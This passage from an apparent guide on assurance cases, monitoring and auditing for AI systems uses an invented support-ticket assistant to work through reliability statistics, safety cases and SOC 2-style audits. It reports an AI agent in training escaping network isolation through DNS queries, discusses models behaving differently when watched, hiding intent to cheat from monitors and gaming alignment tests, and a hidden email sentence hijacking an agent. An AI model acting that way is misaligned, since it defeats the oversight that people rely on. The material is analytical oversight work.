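Failures can also come in runs, for example while an order server is down. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this with a second unknown, the probability that a task fails when the one before it failed. If that probability is 90 per cent, failures come in runs of ten on average. A clean record is then easier to get by luck, because there are only a tenth as many runs as failures, and ACME needs about 300,000 clean tasks to claim a failure rate of one in 10,000.

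Changes in use are harder to correct for. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software reliability is always specific to an environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. If 900 of ACME's 30,000 clean tickets were in Portuguese, those 900 support a claim of only one in 300 for Portuguese. That hardly matters while few customers write in Portuguese. But if a client in Lisbon signs up and half the tickets are then in Portuguese, the record no longer supports the overall claim of one in 10,000, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

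### What an update does to the record

A new version may contain faults that the old one lacked, even if it was meant only as a repair. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit, and that the only apparent way to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. On the strictest view, every update therefore resets the count of trouble-free operation to zero.

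If ACME releases a version every month, no version will handle more than about 155,000 tickets, so observation alone will never support a failure rate much below one in 52,000. To claim a rate of one in a million, ACME would have to leave the assistant unchanged for 600 days.

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases, partly because splitting them would leave too few crashes for a comparison. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the fleet's effect on crashes so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the current release, which might be better or worse than the average. Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, before it goes into service.

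### Carrying evidence forward

Discarding the whole record after a small change seems wasteful. Bayesian inference can keep part of it by treating the old version's record as evidence about the new version. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the new evidence arrives, and few people could justify one in that much detail.

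As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as 85 per cent confidence that the rate is below a certain value. The method then finds, among all the priors that fit this belief, the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose that after July an assessor is 95 per cent sure that version 1.4 fails at most once in 50,000 drafts, and 90 per cent sure that version 1.5 is no worse. In the worst case the two doubts add up, which leaves 85 per cent confidence that version 1.5 fails at most once in 50,000. ACME wants to claim one in 10,000 for the new version. The least favourable prior puts the 85 per cent at exactly one in 50,000 and the other 15 per cent just above one in 10,000, because a clean record does least to separate those two rates. After n clean drafts, the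 confidence in ACME's claim is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is 0.85, ε is 1/50,000 and p is 1/10,000. The result reaches 95 per cent after about 15,000 clean drafts, half as many as the zero-failure formula requires. It depends heavily on how sure the assessor is about the update:

| Confidence that version 1.5 is no worse | Clean drafts needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 9,300 |
| 90% | 15,100 |
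| 80% | 23,100 |
| 60% | 34,300 |

At 60 per cent confidence, the old record saves ACME nothing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a corresponding point about vehicles, for which fairly high prior confidence could reduce the required test miles to a feasible level. ACME would need grounds for such confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and the assessor has no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight harmless updates in a row would therefore justify 90 per cent confidence that the ninth will be harmless, provided that it is the same kind of update. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. ACME might be able to argue that a reworded instruction is the same kind of update as the earlier ones, but it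 could hardly argue this for a new model from its supplier.

Researchers are extending the method to vehicles whose software keeps changing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use safe operation before a software change as evidence of safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. It also describes staged deployment, in which the operator starts with a few vehicles and adds more as their trouble-free record grows. This limits the harm if the change was not an improvement.

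### Language models and agents

These assumptions are harder to justify for a general-purpose language model than for a car. People ask the same model for poems, tax advice and computer code, so its overall failure rate reflects a mix of uses that may not match any particular user's. A million conversations without a failure might include only 300 about drug doses, and those 300 can only support a claim that the failure rate on that subject is below one in 100. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a small change in a program's input can completely change its output. This applies to language models too, since a slightly different question may get a quite different answer.

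An AI agent's failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted per step or per task. An agent that takes 200 steps per task and fails in one step out of 100,000 will fail in about one task out of 500. An operator who quotes the rate per step can make the agent look 200 times as reliable. The steps are also not independent, because an agent that misreads its instructions at step 3 may act on the mistake for the rest of the task.

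An agent also completes fewer tasks when each one takes longer. If a company gives an agent 50 tasks a day and replaces the model after four months, the agent will have done about 6,000 tasks. Completing them all without a failure would be enough to support a claimed failure rate of no more than one in 2,000.

Replaying old work through a new version can partly make up for its short operating record. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight controller with ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while a system with one input a day, which testers could run in a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years. ACME could run July's 155,000 tickets through version 1.5 in advance, but someone would still have to judge 155,000 drafts, and July's tickets contain none of August's new questions. For an agent, the company would also need a working copy of every system the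 agent acts on, because if the new version takes a different first step, those systems will respond differently from then on.

A large volume of use makes it much easier to demonstrate a low failure rate, provided failures are visible and use is fairly steady. A supplier with ten million conversations a day collects three million in about seven hours, so even a version that lasts a month can provide enough evidence of a very low failure rate for common requests. But one failure in a million would mean ten failures a day for this supplier, so it may need to claim a much lower rate than ACME does.

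A large volume of trouble-free operation is little evidence against failures that nobody notices, or failures on subjects that few users have raised so far. It is also little evidence against deliberate attacks, because the formula treats failures as accidents of ordinary use, whereas an attacker searches for an input that causes one. A certain hidden sentence in an email might make an agent forward a customer's file, and three million clean emails from ordinary customers are hardly evidence that no such sentence exists. An attacker who finds the sentence can send it to every company that uses the agent.

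## How monitoring results support an argument that a system is safe or fit for use

At the end of July, ACME's head of support must decide whether to let the assistant keep drafting replies. ACME has an estimated leak rate, a log and the experience of 155,000 drafts, but none of these is enough on its own. A leak in one draft out of 200 might be tolerable if support agents stop most of those drafts, but not if they approve them unread. Someone therefore has to write down how the results combine to inform the decision.

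Engineers call such a document an assurance case, or a safety case if its main claim is about safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rise blocks have since adopted it, and several AI companies now want to use it for their most capable models.

### The parts of a case

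A case starts from a top claim about a system in a particular use. Few top claims can be tested directly, so the writer divides them into sub-claims that are narrow enough to check against evidence. *Annexe 5* of the AI guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, describes the argument as the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. Assumptions are claims that the writer takes as true without further support.

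DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, gives an example of a safety argument in its article *AssuranceOps*. The top claim is that an autonomous ship can navigate safely in fog. The sub-claims are that its vision model copes with poor visibility and that its navigation system stays robust in those conditions. Simulations, test results and monitoring logs can support both sub-claims. Whoever makes the argument still has to explain why the sub-claims are enough to establish the top claim, since a crew that relied too heavily on the automation could run the ship aground even if both were true.

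Writers often do not explain why their evidence is enough to support a safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline of a safety case for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, for this omission. The outline cites evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but does not argue why that evidence suffices.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 series is the main set of standards for assurance. Part 1 sets out the vocabulary, including the definitions of "assurance" and "claim" used earlier. Part 2 covers the assurance case, part 3 the integrity levels a system may need, and part 4 assurance over a system's life. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the writer draws the case as a tree of claims, with boxes for context, assumptions and justifications. Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) is a simpler scheme with the three elements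 in its name. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a common data model for cases. A case can follow any of these standards or schemes correctly and still contain a bad argument.

### A case for the support-ticket assistant

A small case for ACME, with invented figures, might look like this:

```
CLAIM  Version 1.4 is fit to draft replies for the support desk
  A    At most 0.2% of replies sent contain readable personal data
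       A1  At most 0.7% of drafts contain it
       A2  Support agents stop at least 74% of those drafts
  B    The assistant never uses another customer's order
  C    At most 2% of summaries seriously misstate the message

ASSUMPTIONS
  1    Live tickets resemble the tickets in ACME's tests
  2    The supplier has not changed the model
  3    The log covers every draft
```

A rests on multiplying the share of drafts that leak by the share of leaks that agents miss. ACME's sample put the July leak rate for drafts between 0.3 and 0.7 per cent. ACME also planted leaks in 200 drafts, and agents stopped 160 of them, which gives an interval of about 74 to 85 per cent for the share of leaks they stop. In the worst case, 0.7 per cent of drafts leak and agents miss 26 per cent of those, so about 0.18 per cent of replies leak. This assumes that agents notice real leaks as often as planted ones.

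ACME's July sample did not show that the leak rate for drafts was within the company's own limit of 0.5 per cent. The case instead uses 0.7 per cent and relies on the agents. That may be reasonable, because customers see only the replies and not the drafts, but the case must also report the result against the 0.5 per cent limit.

The step from sub-claims A, B and C to the top claim is weaker, because all three stay true even if the assistant invents a refund policy in its reply to a correctly summarised message. A list of passed thresholds would hide this gap, whereas anyone who reads the case can ask what else "fit" should cover.

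### Three uses of a monitoring result

Monitoring results enter the case at different points, and a bad result has different consequences at each:

| Monitoring result | Place in the case | Use | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rate in sampled drafts | A1 | Supports a claim | Too many drafts leak |
| No serious error in 200 summaries checked by people | C | Supports a claim | Too many summaries are wrong |
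| Share of tickets in English | Assumption 1 | Checks an assumption | ACME's tests may no longer apply |
| Model identifier in each log entry | Assumption 2 | Checks an assumption | Results from the old model may no longer apply |
| Supplier's invoice compared with the log | Assumption 3 | Checks an assumption | The other rates may leave out some drafts |
| Planted leaks that agents stopped | A2 | Shows that a safeguard works | Leaks reach customers more often than ACME thought |

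A failed assumption leaves a claim without support but does not make it false. If half the tickets start arriving in Portuguese, the assistant may leak no more than before, but ACME can no longer show this because it measured its scanner's detection rate on English drafts.

The same figure can support one claim and weaken another. Suppose ACME installs a filter that blocks drafts containing personal data, and it blocks 400 drafts in August. This suggests that the filter works at least some of the time, but also that the assistant is producing many drafts with personal data. A month with no blocked drafts could mean that the assistant has improved or that the filter has stopped working. ACME can distinguish the two by sending the filter a few test drafts containing personal data every day.

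### Indicators that can prove a claim false

UL 4600, an American safety standard written mainly for driverless vehicles, calls for safety performance indicators, each of which explicitly links a metric and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

An indicator for claim B would count the times the assistant used an order whose customer number differed from the one it had looked up. Its threshold would be zero, because a single case would disprove "never". The assistant's average response time, by contrast, is an ordinary performance indicator. If it doubles, customers may be annoyed, but no claim in ACME's case has failed.

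Claims about rates are less clear-cut, because a small sample can cross the threshold by chance. ACME therefore needs to decide in advance how much evidence establishes a breach. Requiring more evidence reduces the chance of withdrawing a true claim but leaves false claims in place for longer.

However many indicators ACME sets, they can only disprove claims that someone wrote down.

### Cases that change during operation

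A traditional assurance case is finished before the system enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a talk from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the reasoning that the case must establish enough confidence to approve the system, and that if the argument has to change once operation begins, it was invalid from the start. This standard is demanding even for an aircraft part, and it would make every case for an assistant with a new version each month invalid within weeks.

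Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a safety case that engineers keep revising while the system runs, so that they can act on weaknesses before an accident. They motivated the idea with an aviation example and identified what a formal version would require. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines this approach with a safety case built from connected modules. If ACME used such a case and changed its order lookup, it could review the module on order data without reviewing the one on summaries, provided the two were independent.

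In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, in which software links safety performance indicators to the claims they bear on. After a change or a breach, people can use these links to find the parts of the case that need revision. The team demonstrated the approach on a template for an argument about cyberattack capabilities.

Most of this is still design work. In 2023, eight years after the original proposal, Denney and colleagues still described extending safety cases to operational changes as "ongoing work". DNV proposes reassessing a case whenever the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence becomes available. It argues that companies could avoid costly recertification by reviewing only the affected modules. DNV sells assurance services, and its article gives no trial results.

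### One update, step by step

Ticket 48213 shows what a dynamic case could add. ACME had no indicator for claim B in July and learned of the leak from a customer three weeks later. With the indicator described above, the update might go like this:

1. **The indicator fires.** At 10:42:06 the assistant looks up customer C-2291 and falls back on an order belonging to C-1874. The software compares the two numbers and raises an alert, more than seven minutes before staff-17 sends the reply.
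2. **ACME withdraws the claim.** Claim B is false, and the top claim depends on it. ACME can no longer say that version 1.4 is fit for the support desk, although A and C may still hold.
3. **Someone decides what to do.** The head of support could shut the assistant down, but chooses to turn off the fallback and send tickets with failed lookups straight to a person. A search of the log finds 212 fallbacks in July, nine of them with the wrong customer's order. ACME contacts the customers affected.
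4. **ACME revises the case.** Version 1.5 refuses a stored order unless the customer numbers match. ACME replays all 212 fallbacks, finds no mismatch and restores claim B with the replay as evidence. The figures behind A and C came from version 1.4, so ACME has to measure them again or argue that the repair cannot have affected them.

The old claim should stay in the record, with the date and reason for its withdrawal, so that a later reader can ask why ACME believed it. If ACME relied on a design document that described the fallback as safe, and nobody tested the fallback, other claims with the same kind of support are worth rechecking.

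Software can do the first step, which is to find the claims that depend on B. The decision in step 3 requires weighing the harm of further leaks against the harm of a slower support desk, and no threshold in the case determines the outcome.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a news report from 日本時事新聞, describes an incident at OpenAI in September 2026. An AI agent in training found a way out of an environment meant to restrict its network access. It sent questions to an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers.

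The alert showed that the monitoring had worked but the isolation had failed. Most of the delay came after detection. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

### What OpenAI requires

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI published a paper on safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

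On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. The company requires a safety review of each model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. If there are not enough grounds to consider the model safe, OpenAI may stop training or withhold it, according to 日本時事新聞.

The September proposal covers training, which partly addresses a criticism Feakins and colleagues made in March. They found that safety cases for frontier AI usually concern the moment of release and amount to a claim that the developer tested the model and found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step in the argument for their safety. They also warn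 against making a separate case for each stage, because a choice made in training can determine which faults are detectable after release.

An assurance case can also be well structured but lack the measurements it needs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A developer could claim in an assurance case that a system won't try to do this, but have no result good enough to support the claim.

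### When silence is evidence

Much of the evidence in a safety case is the absence of alarms. How strongly that absence supports a claim depends on how likely an alarm would have been if the claim were false.

Let p be the confidence in the claim before the monitoring period. Let d be the probability of an alarm during the period if the claim is false, and f the probability of an alarm if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the confidence after a silent period is

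p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

Suppose ACME is 80 per cent confident in claim B before August, and its monitor has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each month.

| Chance of an alarm in August if B is false | Confidence in B after a silent August |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

In the first row, the monitor is as likely to raise an alert when the claim is true as when it is false, so the absence of an alert is no evidence for the claim. The quality gate that Zhang and colleagues examined at a coffee brand was nearly as uninformative.

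The value of d covers the whole month, so it can be high even if the scanner misses most leaks. If a fault produces ten leaks in August and the scanner has an independent 20 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance of at least one alarm is 89 per cent. But if the fault always produces phone numbers in a form the scanner cannot detect, the chance is close to zero however many leaks there are.

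This also limits how much a long period without alarms can prove. Suppose the monthly detection rate is 50 per cent and false alarms never happen. If each month gives an independent chance of detection, twelve months without an alarm raise ACME's confidence that the fault is absent from 80 to 99.99 per cent. But if the monitor either always detects this kind of fault or never does, and ACME thinks each is equally likely, the first month raises its confidence to 89 per cent and the other eleven add nothing. ACME would learn more by spending an afternoon planting faults to see whether the monitor detects them than by waiting another year.

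A very sensitive monitor can also raise many false alarms. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, OpenAI's September guidelines call for monitors that catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour. If a monitor detects 99 per cent of faults but also raises an alarm in half of all faultless months, silence is strong evidence that nothing is wrong, but it occurs in only half of the faultless months. Each alarm only roughly doubles the odds of a fault, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously. To guard against this, OpenAI's guidelines require the training run to pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a deadline.

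### Behaviour under observation

The calculation assumes that monitoring does not change the system's behaviour. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, and a model might do the same when it detects monitoring. OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track whether models do this in tests.

Suppose a monitor has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a planted fault within a month. ACME thinks that if claim B is false, there is an even chance that the misbehaviour appears only where the model believes nobody is looking. For that kind of fault the monitor can fire only by accident, at its false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The overall chance of an alarm falls from 90 to 47.5 per cent, and a silent month raises ACME's confidence to 88 per cent instead of 97. (The example borrows ACME's numbers, but nothing suggests that its assistant would behave this way.)

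If a model behaves well because a company monitors every conversation, customers still get good behaviour, so a claim about monitored use stands, but a claim that the company could safely switch the monitoring off does not. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that a case for a very dangerous system could argue either that its safeguards work or that the system would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. Good behaviour that depends on monitoring weakens the second argument far more, because that argument rests on what the model would do without the safeguards.

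Companies can remove some of the clues. If ACME reviews one draft in a hundred, it should select drafts from the log after the assistant has written them, so that nothing marks a draft for review while the assistant is writing it. Planted tickets need the same kinds of spelling mistakes and forwarded email threads as real ones.

Another approach is to measure how easy a model is to monitor, which OpenAI does during training and before release, according to 日本時事新聞. A model that writes its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing it down. But if a developer trains a model to avoid alarms, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing down its intention. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms because it was detecting less of the cheating, and relying on an old detection rate would make this look like progress. Cotra raises the same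 doubt about tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, because good scores may show only that training taught the model to game the tests.

### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

Someone writing a safety case is trying to show that a system is safe, so they will naturally look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the Nimrod fleet had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

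Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it merely endorses a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues see the same worry in AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases affect developers' thinking badly. Greenblatt says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. This is how safety cases should work, but the one for the Nimrod aircraft did not work this way.

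There is also little evidence of how often safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe in *Safety Cases* that proponents have defended the method with theories of argument, such as the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's, and with plausible common-sense reasons. Neither shows whether systems with safety cases have fewer accidents.

One remedy is to write the doubts into the case. Specialists call a reason why a claim or an inference might be wrong a "defeater", and it stays open until someone answers it. ACME's list might begin like this:

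| Doubt | Affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may recognise planted leaks | A2 | Open |
| ACME chose the 0.7% figure after seeing July's results | A1 | Open until August's figures arrive |
| The stored order may belong to someone else | B | Confirmed on ticket 48213; claim withdrawn |
| An invented refund policy breaks no sub-claim | Top claim | Accepted; ACME will add a sub-claim |

Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to 卜, another team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately estimates the risk. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Other AI researchers have proposed that reviewers also read a full "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case's inventors meant it to replace the safety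 case, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected it.

A dissent report seems more practical for a company of ACME's size, but its author still works for the company and may know that a launch date depends on the report's conclusion. The list of doubts has a similar weakness if the person who writes the case can mark doubts as answered. ACME could require someone outside the support department, or an independent reviewer, to close each doubt. A client comparing suppliers should also be wary of rewarding the shortest list, because a supplier can shorten its list by searching less thoroughly.

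## How auditors test monitoring evidence

Suppose ACME keeps the filter that blocks drafts containing personal data. Each blocked draft raises an alert, which a member of staff must review within one working day. The reviewer must record whether the leak was real and, if it was, remove the data before a reply goes out. Auditors call a safeguard like this a control. Without an audit, ACME's clients have only its word that staff carry out the control. An auditor, who did not produce the records, can assess it against stated criteria and give an opinion.

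### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the accountants' standard for such work, requires the auditor to obtain "sufficient appropriate evidence", where "sufficient" refers to quantity and "appropriate" to quality. Ten thousand alerts may be sufficient but not appropriate if the log they come from has unexplained gaps. A single alert is not sufficient, even if its perfect history makes it appropriate.

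The auditor has to consider evidence that contradicts ACME's report as well as evidence that supports it. If ACME's dashboard shows fewer alerts than the filter's log, the auditor must find out why. ACME's managers must also confirm in writing that they have handed over everything relevant. Written confirmation makes it harder for them to excuse an omission later, but it does not help the auditor find one.

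How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the level of assurance. At either level, the risk is that the auditor approves a report that is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect a reader's decisions. Reasonable assurance requires the auditor to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance allows a higher risk, but the work must still increase readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount.

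| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| How ACME prepared its report | The auditor considers the process | The auditor evaluates the controls over the process and confirms, by more than asking staff, that they exist |
| Whether those controls worked | No general duty to test | The auditor must test them before relying on them, or if other tests cannot give enough evidence |
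| Signs of a material error | The auditor investigates until the matter is settled | The auditor reassesses the risks and changes the planned tests |
| Typical conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that suggests a material error" | "In our opinion, the report is correct in all material respects" |

An auditor giving limited assurance could write "nothing has come to our attention" after careful work or very little. The report must therefore summarise what the auditor did and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

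The duty to test controls is especially important for machine-made records, because no auditor can compare each of ACME's millions of log entries with what actually happened. Instead, the auditor has to establish that the software and people that produce the entries work reliably.

### Design at one date and operation over a year

Many software companies give their clients a SOC 2 report, a format American accountants use for service providers. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, and it lists the auditor's tests and their results, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* gives the common period as 12 months, though it can range from six to 18.

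For a Type 1 report, the auditor could read ACME's procedure for reviewing alerts, confirm that the alert queue exists and watch someone handle one alert, so ACME could pass on the day it switched on the filter. For a Type 2 report, the auditor has to find out whether staff reviewed alerts in November. An auditor who wasn't there throughout the month can only do this by examining November's records.

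With ACME's 180-day retention period, about half of the scan evidence would be gone by the end of a 12-month audit period. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw from the work. ACME therefore needs to set its retention period before the audit period starts.

A clean Type 2 report also covers less than many readers assume. The auditor judges whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its own commitments to customers, under criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. If ACME made no commitment about the accuracy of its summaries, the auditor may never look at them. ACME can also "carve out" a supplier, which excludes the supplier's controls, such as those over changes to the language model, from the audit.

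### A test of the alert reviews

Suppose ACME extends its retention period, and an auditor examines the year from August 2025 to July 2026. The filter raised 4,800 alerts in that time.

Before testing, the auditor defines the population (every alert in the year, including those that software closed automatically) and what counts as a mishandled alert. This could be a late review, a missing decision, a wrong decision or a real leak that reached a customer anyway.

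ACME then supplies a list of the 4,800 alerts, and the auditor checks that it is complete. The alert numbers should have no gaps, and the total should match the number of blocked drafts in the filter's log. The auditor should run the query that produces the list, or watch someone run it, because an ACME engineer could leave out a category by accident.

Even a complete list of alerts will not include a leak that raised no alert, so the auditor has to look for such leaks in the drafts themselves. A random sample of 59 drafts would be of little use, because at a leak rate of 0.5 per cent it has only about a one-in-four chance of containing a leak. Searching all the stored drafts with a different scanner would work better.

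For the reviews themselves, 59 alerts are enough to support a modest claim. The auditor, not ACME, picks them at random from the whole year and traces each one from the alert to the reply. The working notes for one might look like this:

```
alert 1,544         raised 14:02; draft 140772 blocked; phone number found
decision            14:31, staff-09: "real leak, number removed"
reply               sent 14:33; no phone number in the text
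auditor's reading   number belonged to another customer; decision correct
result              handled properly
```

The fourth line is the most valuable. The auditor reads the draft and decides whether it contains a leak before looking at staff-09's decision. Without this step, the test would show only that someone clicked a button in time. Checking the timing doesn't require a sample, because the auditor's software can recalculate the delay for all 4,800 alerts and compare the result with the figure ACME reported.

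If staff handled all 59 alerts properly, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident, by the same zero-failure formula as for clean drafts, that they mishandled fewer than 5 per cent of the year's alerts. With 4,800 alerts in the year, that could still be almost 240. To support a limit of 1 per cent, the auditor would need to test 299 alerts and find no failures. If staff mishandled one of the 59, the limit rises to about 8 per cent, and the auditor should find out whether the cause affected other alerts.

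A sample can easily miss failures that cluster in a short period. If a temporary worker spent one week closing every alert without reading it, that would affect about 92 alerts, and the sample would have nearly a one-in-three chance of including none of them. The auditor could look for such weeks directly, for example by searching for alerts closed within seconds.

### Evidence for an internal auditor

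A company can also employ its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that examines the company's controls and reports directly to the board. Such auditors can see more than most outsiders because sensitive material doesn't have to leave the company. Outsiders may still distrust their work because the company is assessing itself. An external auditor can use that work under ISAE 3000, but only after evaluating the department's objectivity, competence and methods.

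Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four types. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, describes what the company intends. Procedural information describes how it plans to carry out those intentions. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff actually do, and technical information includes system logs and the model itself. An auditor who has only structural and procedural information can judge the design of a control but not whether it works. For example, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but it had left known vulnerabilities unrepaired.

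The paper's appendix lists evidence for each phase of a model's life, with a sample test for each item. These are some of them:

| Phase | Evidence | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Full minutes of the board and risk committee | Did a release go ahead despite safety concerns that nobody had resolved? |
| Data governance | Logs of content removed from training data | Did the filters catch known kinds of harmful content? |
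| Model development | Saved copies of the model's weights | Is the model in use the one that went through the safety tests? |
| Evaluation before release | Full reports from testers who attacked the model | Did the repairs fix the cause, or only block the testers' exact prompts? |
| Monitoring after release | Audit trail and security logs | What do blocked attacks reveal about the attackers and the controls? |
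| Monitoring after release | Incident reports | Did each incident lead to a suitable change? |

Only the last two rows concern records from use. The test for logs starts from attacks the company detected, so an auditor would also have to search for attacks it missed. Gomez and colleagues do say elsewhere that technical access lets auditors verify whether logging is complete.

In one invented example of an audit finding, a company deleted key data under its standard retention rule before anyone could investigate an incident. This problem would be familiar to ACME. The suggested remedy is to keep flagged sessions longer, for example 90 days.

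The paper is a design proposal and does not test such a department. It reports little evidence that assurance at frontier companies extended beyond particular technical claims to governance and organisational controls.

### Audits so far

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, with rules in effect since July 2023, produced some of the first compulsory AI audits. The law requires an independent "bias audit" that compares how often a tool favours applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, describe how their company, BABL AI, carried out such audits. The hiring company tests its own tool and submits the evidence. The auditors check the evidence against published criteria, then verify it, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. They also ask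 who in the company is accountable for bias and whether that person has the power to change the product, although the law requires neither.

At frontier companies, outside assessors have mostly examined models and risk assessments:

- METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It saw evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards, held interviews and received answers to a checklist. Gomez and colleagues note that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence directly.
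- METR also reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether outsiders could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses. For this it used documents alone.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for a limited time and at a limited rate.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list the deepest access they knew of in January 2026. It consisted of queries to models (including versions without the usual refusals), some internal documents, reasoning traces, one staff interview and private statements from the companies. The list does not include production logs. Some leading developers commission SOC 2 audits, but those concern conventional security. A company could therefore have a clean SOC 2 report even if no outsider had tested its records of how its models behave in use.

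### Four levels for frontier audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a three-week test from a multi-year inspection:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, key staff | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
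| AAL-2 | Months; a partial view inside the model, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
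| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They count METR's sabotage review among the first AAL-1 audits, but concede that some professions would not call such a short engagement an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026, and thought the higher levels might be possible during 2027 if large investments began soon.

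The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one system can still mislead. An auditor might approve ACME's assistant while staff use a version without the filter internally, or might test settings that ACME changes a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

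Miles Brundage has founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent safety audits (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans pilot projects but does not intend to become a regular auditor. It therefore has less commercial interest in these audits than an audit firm would.

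### Who pays and who opens the door

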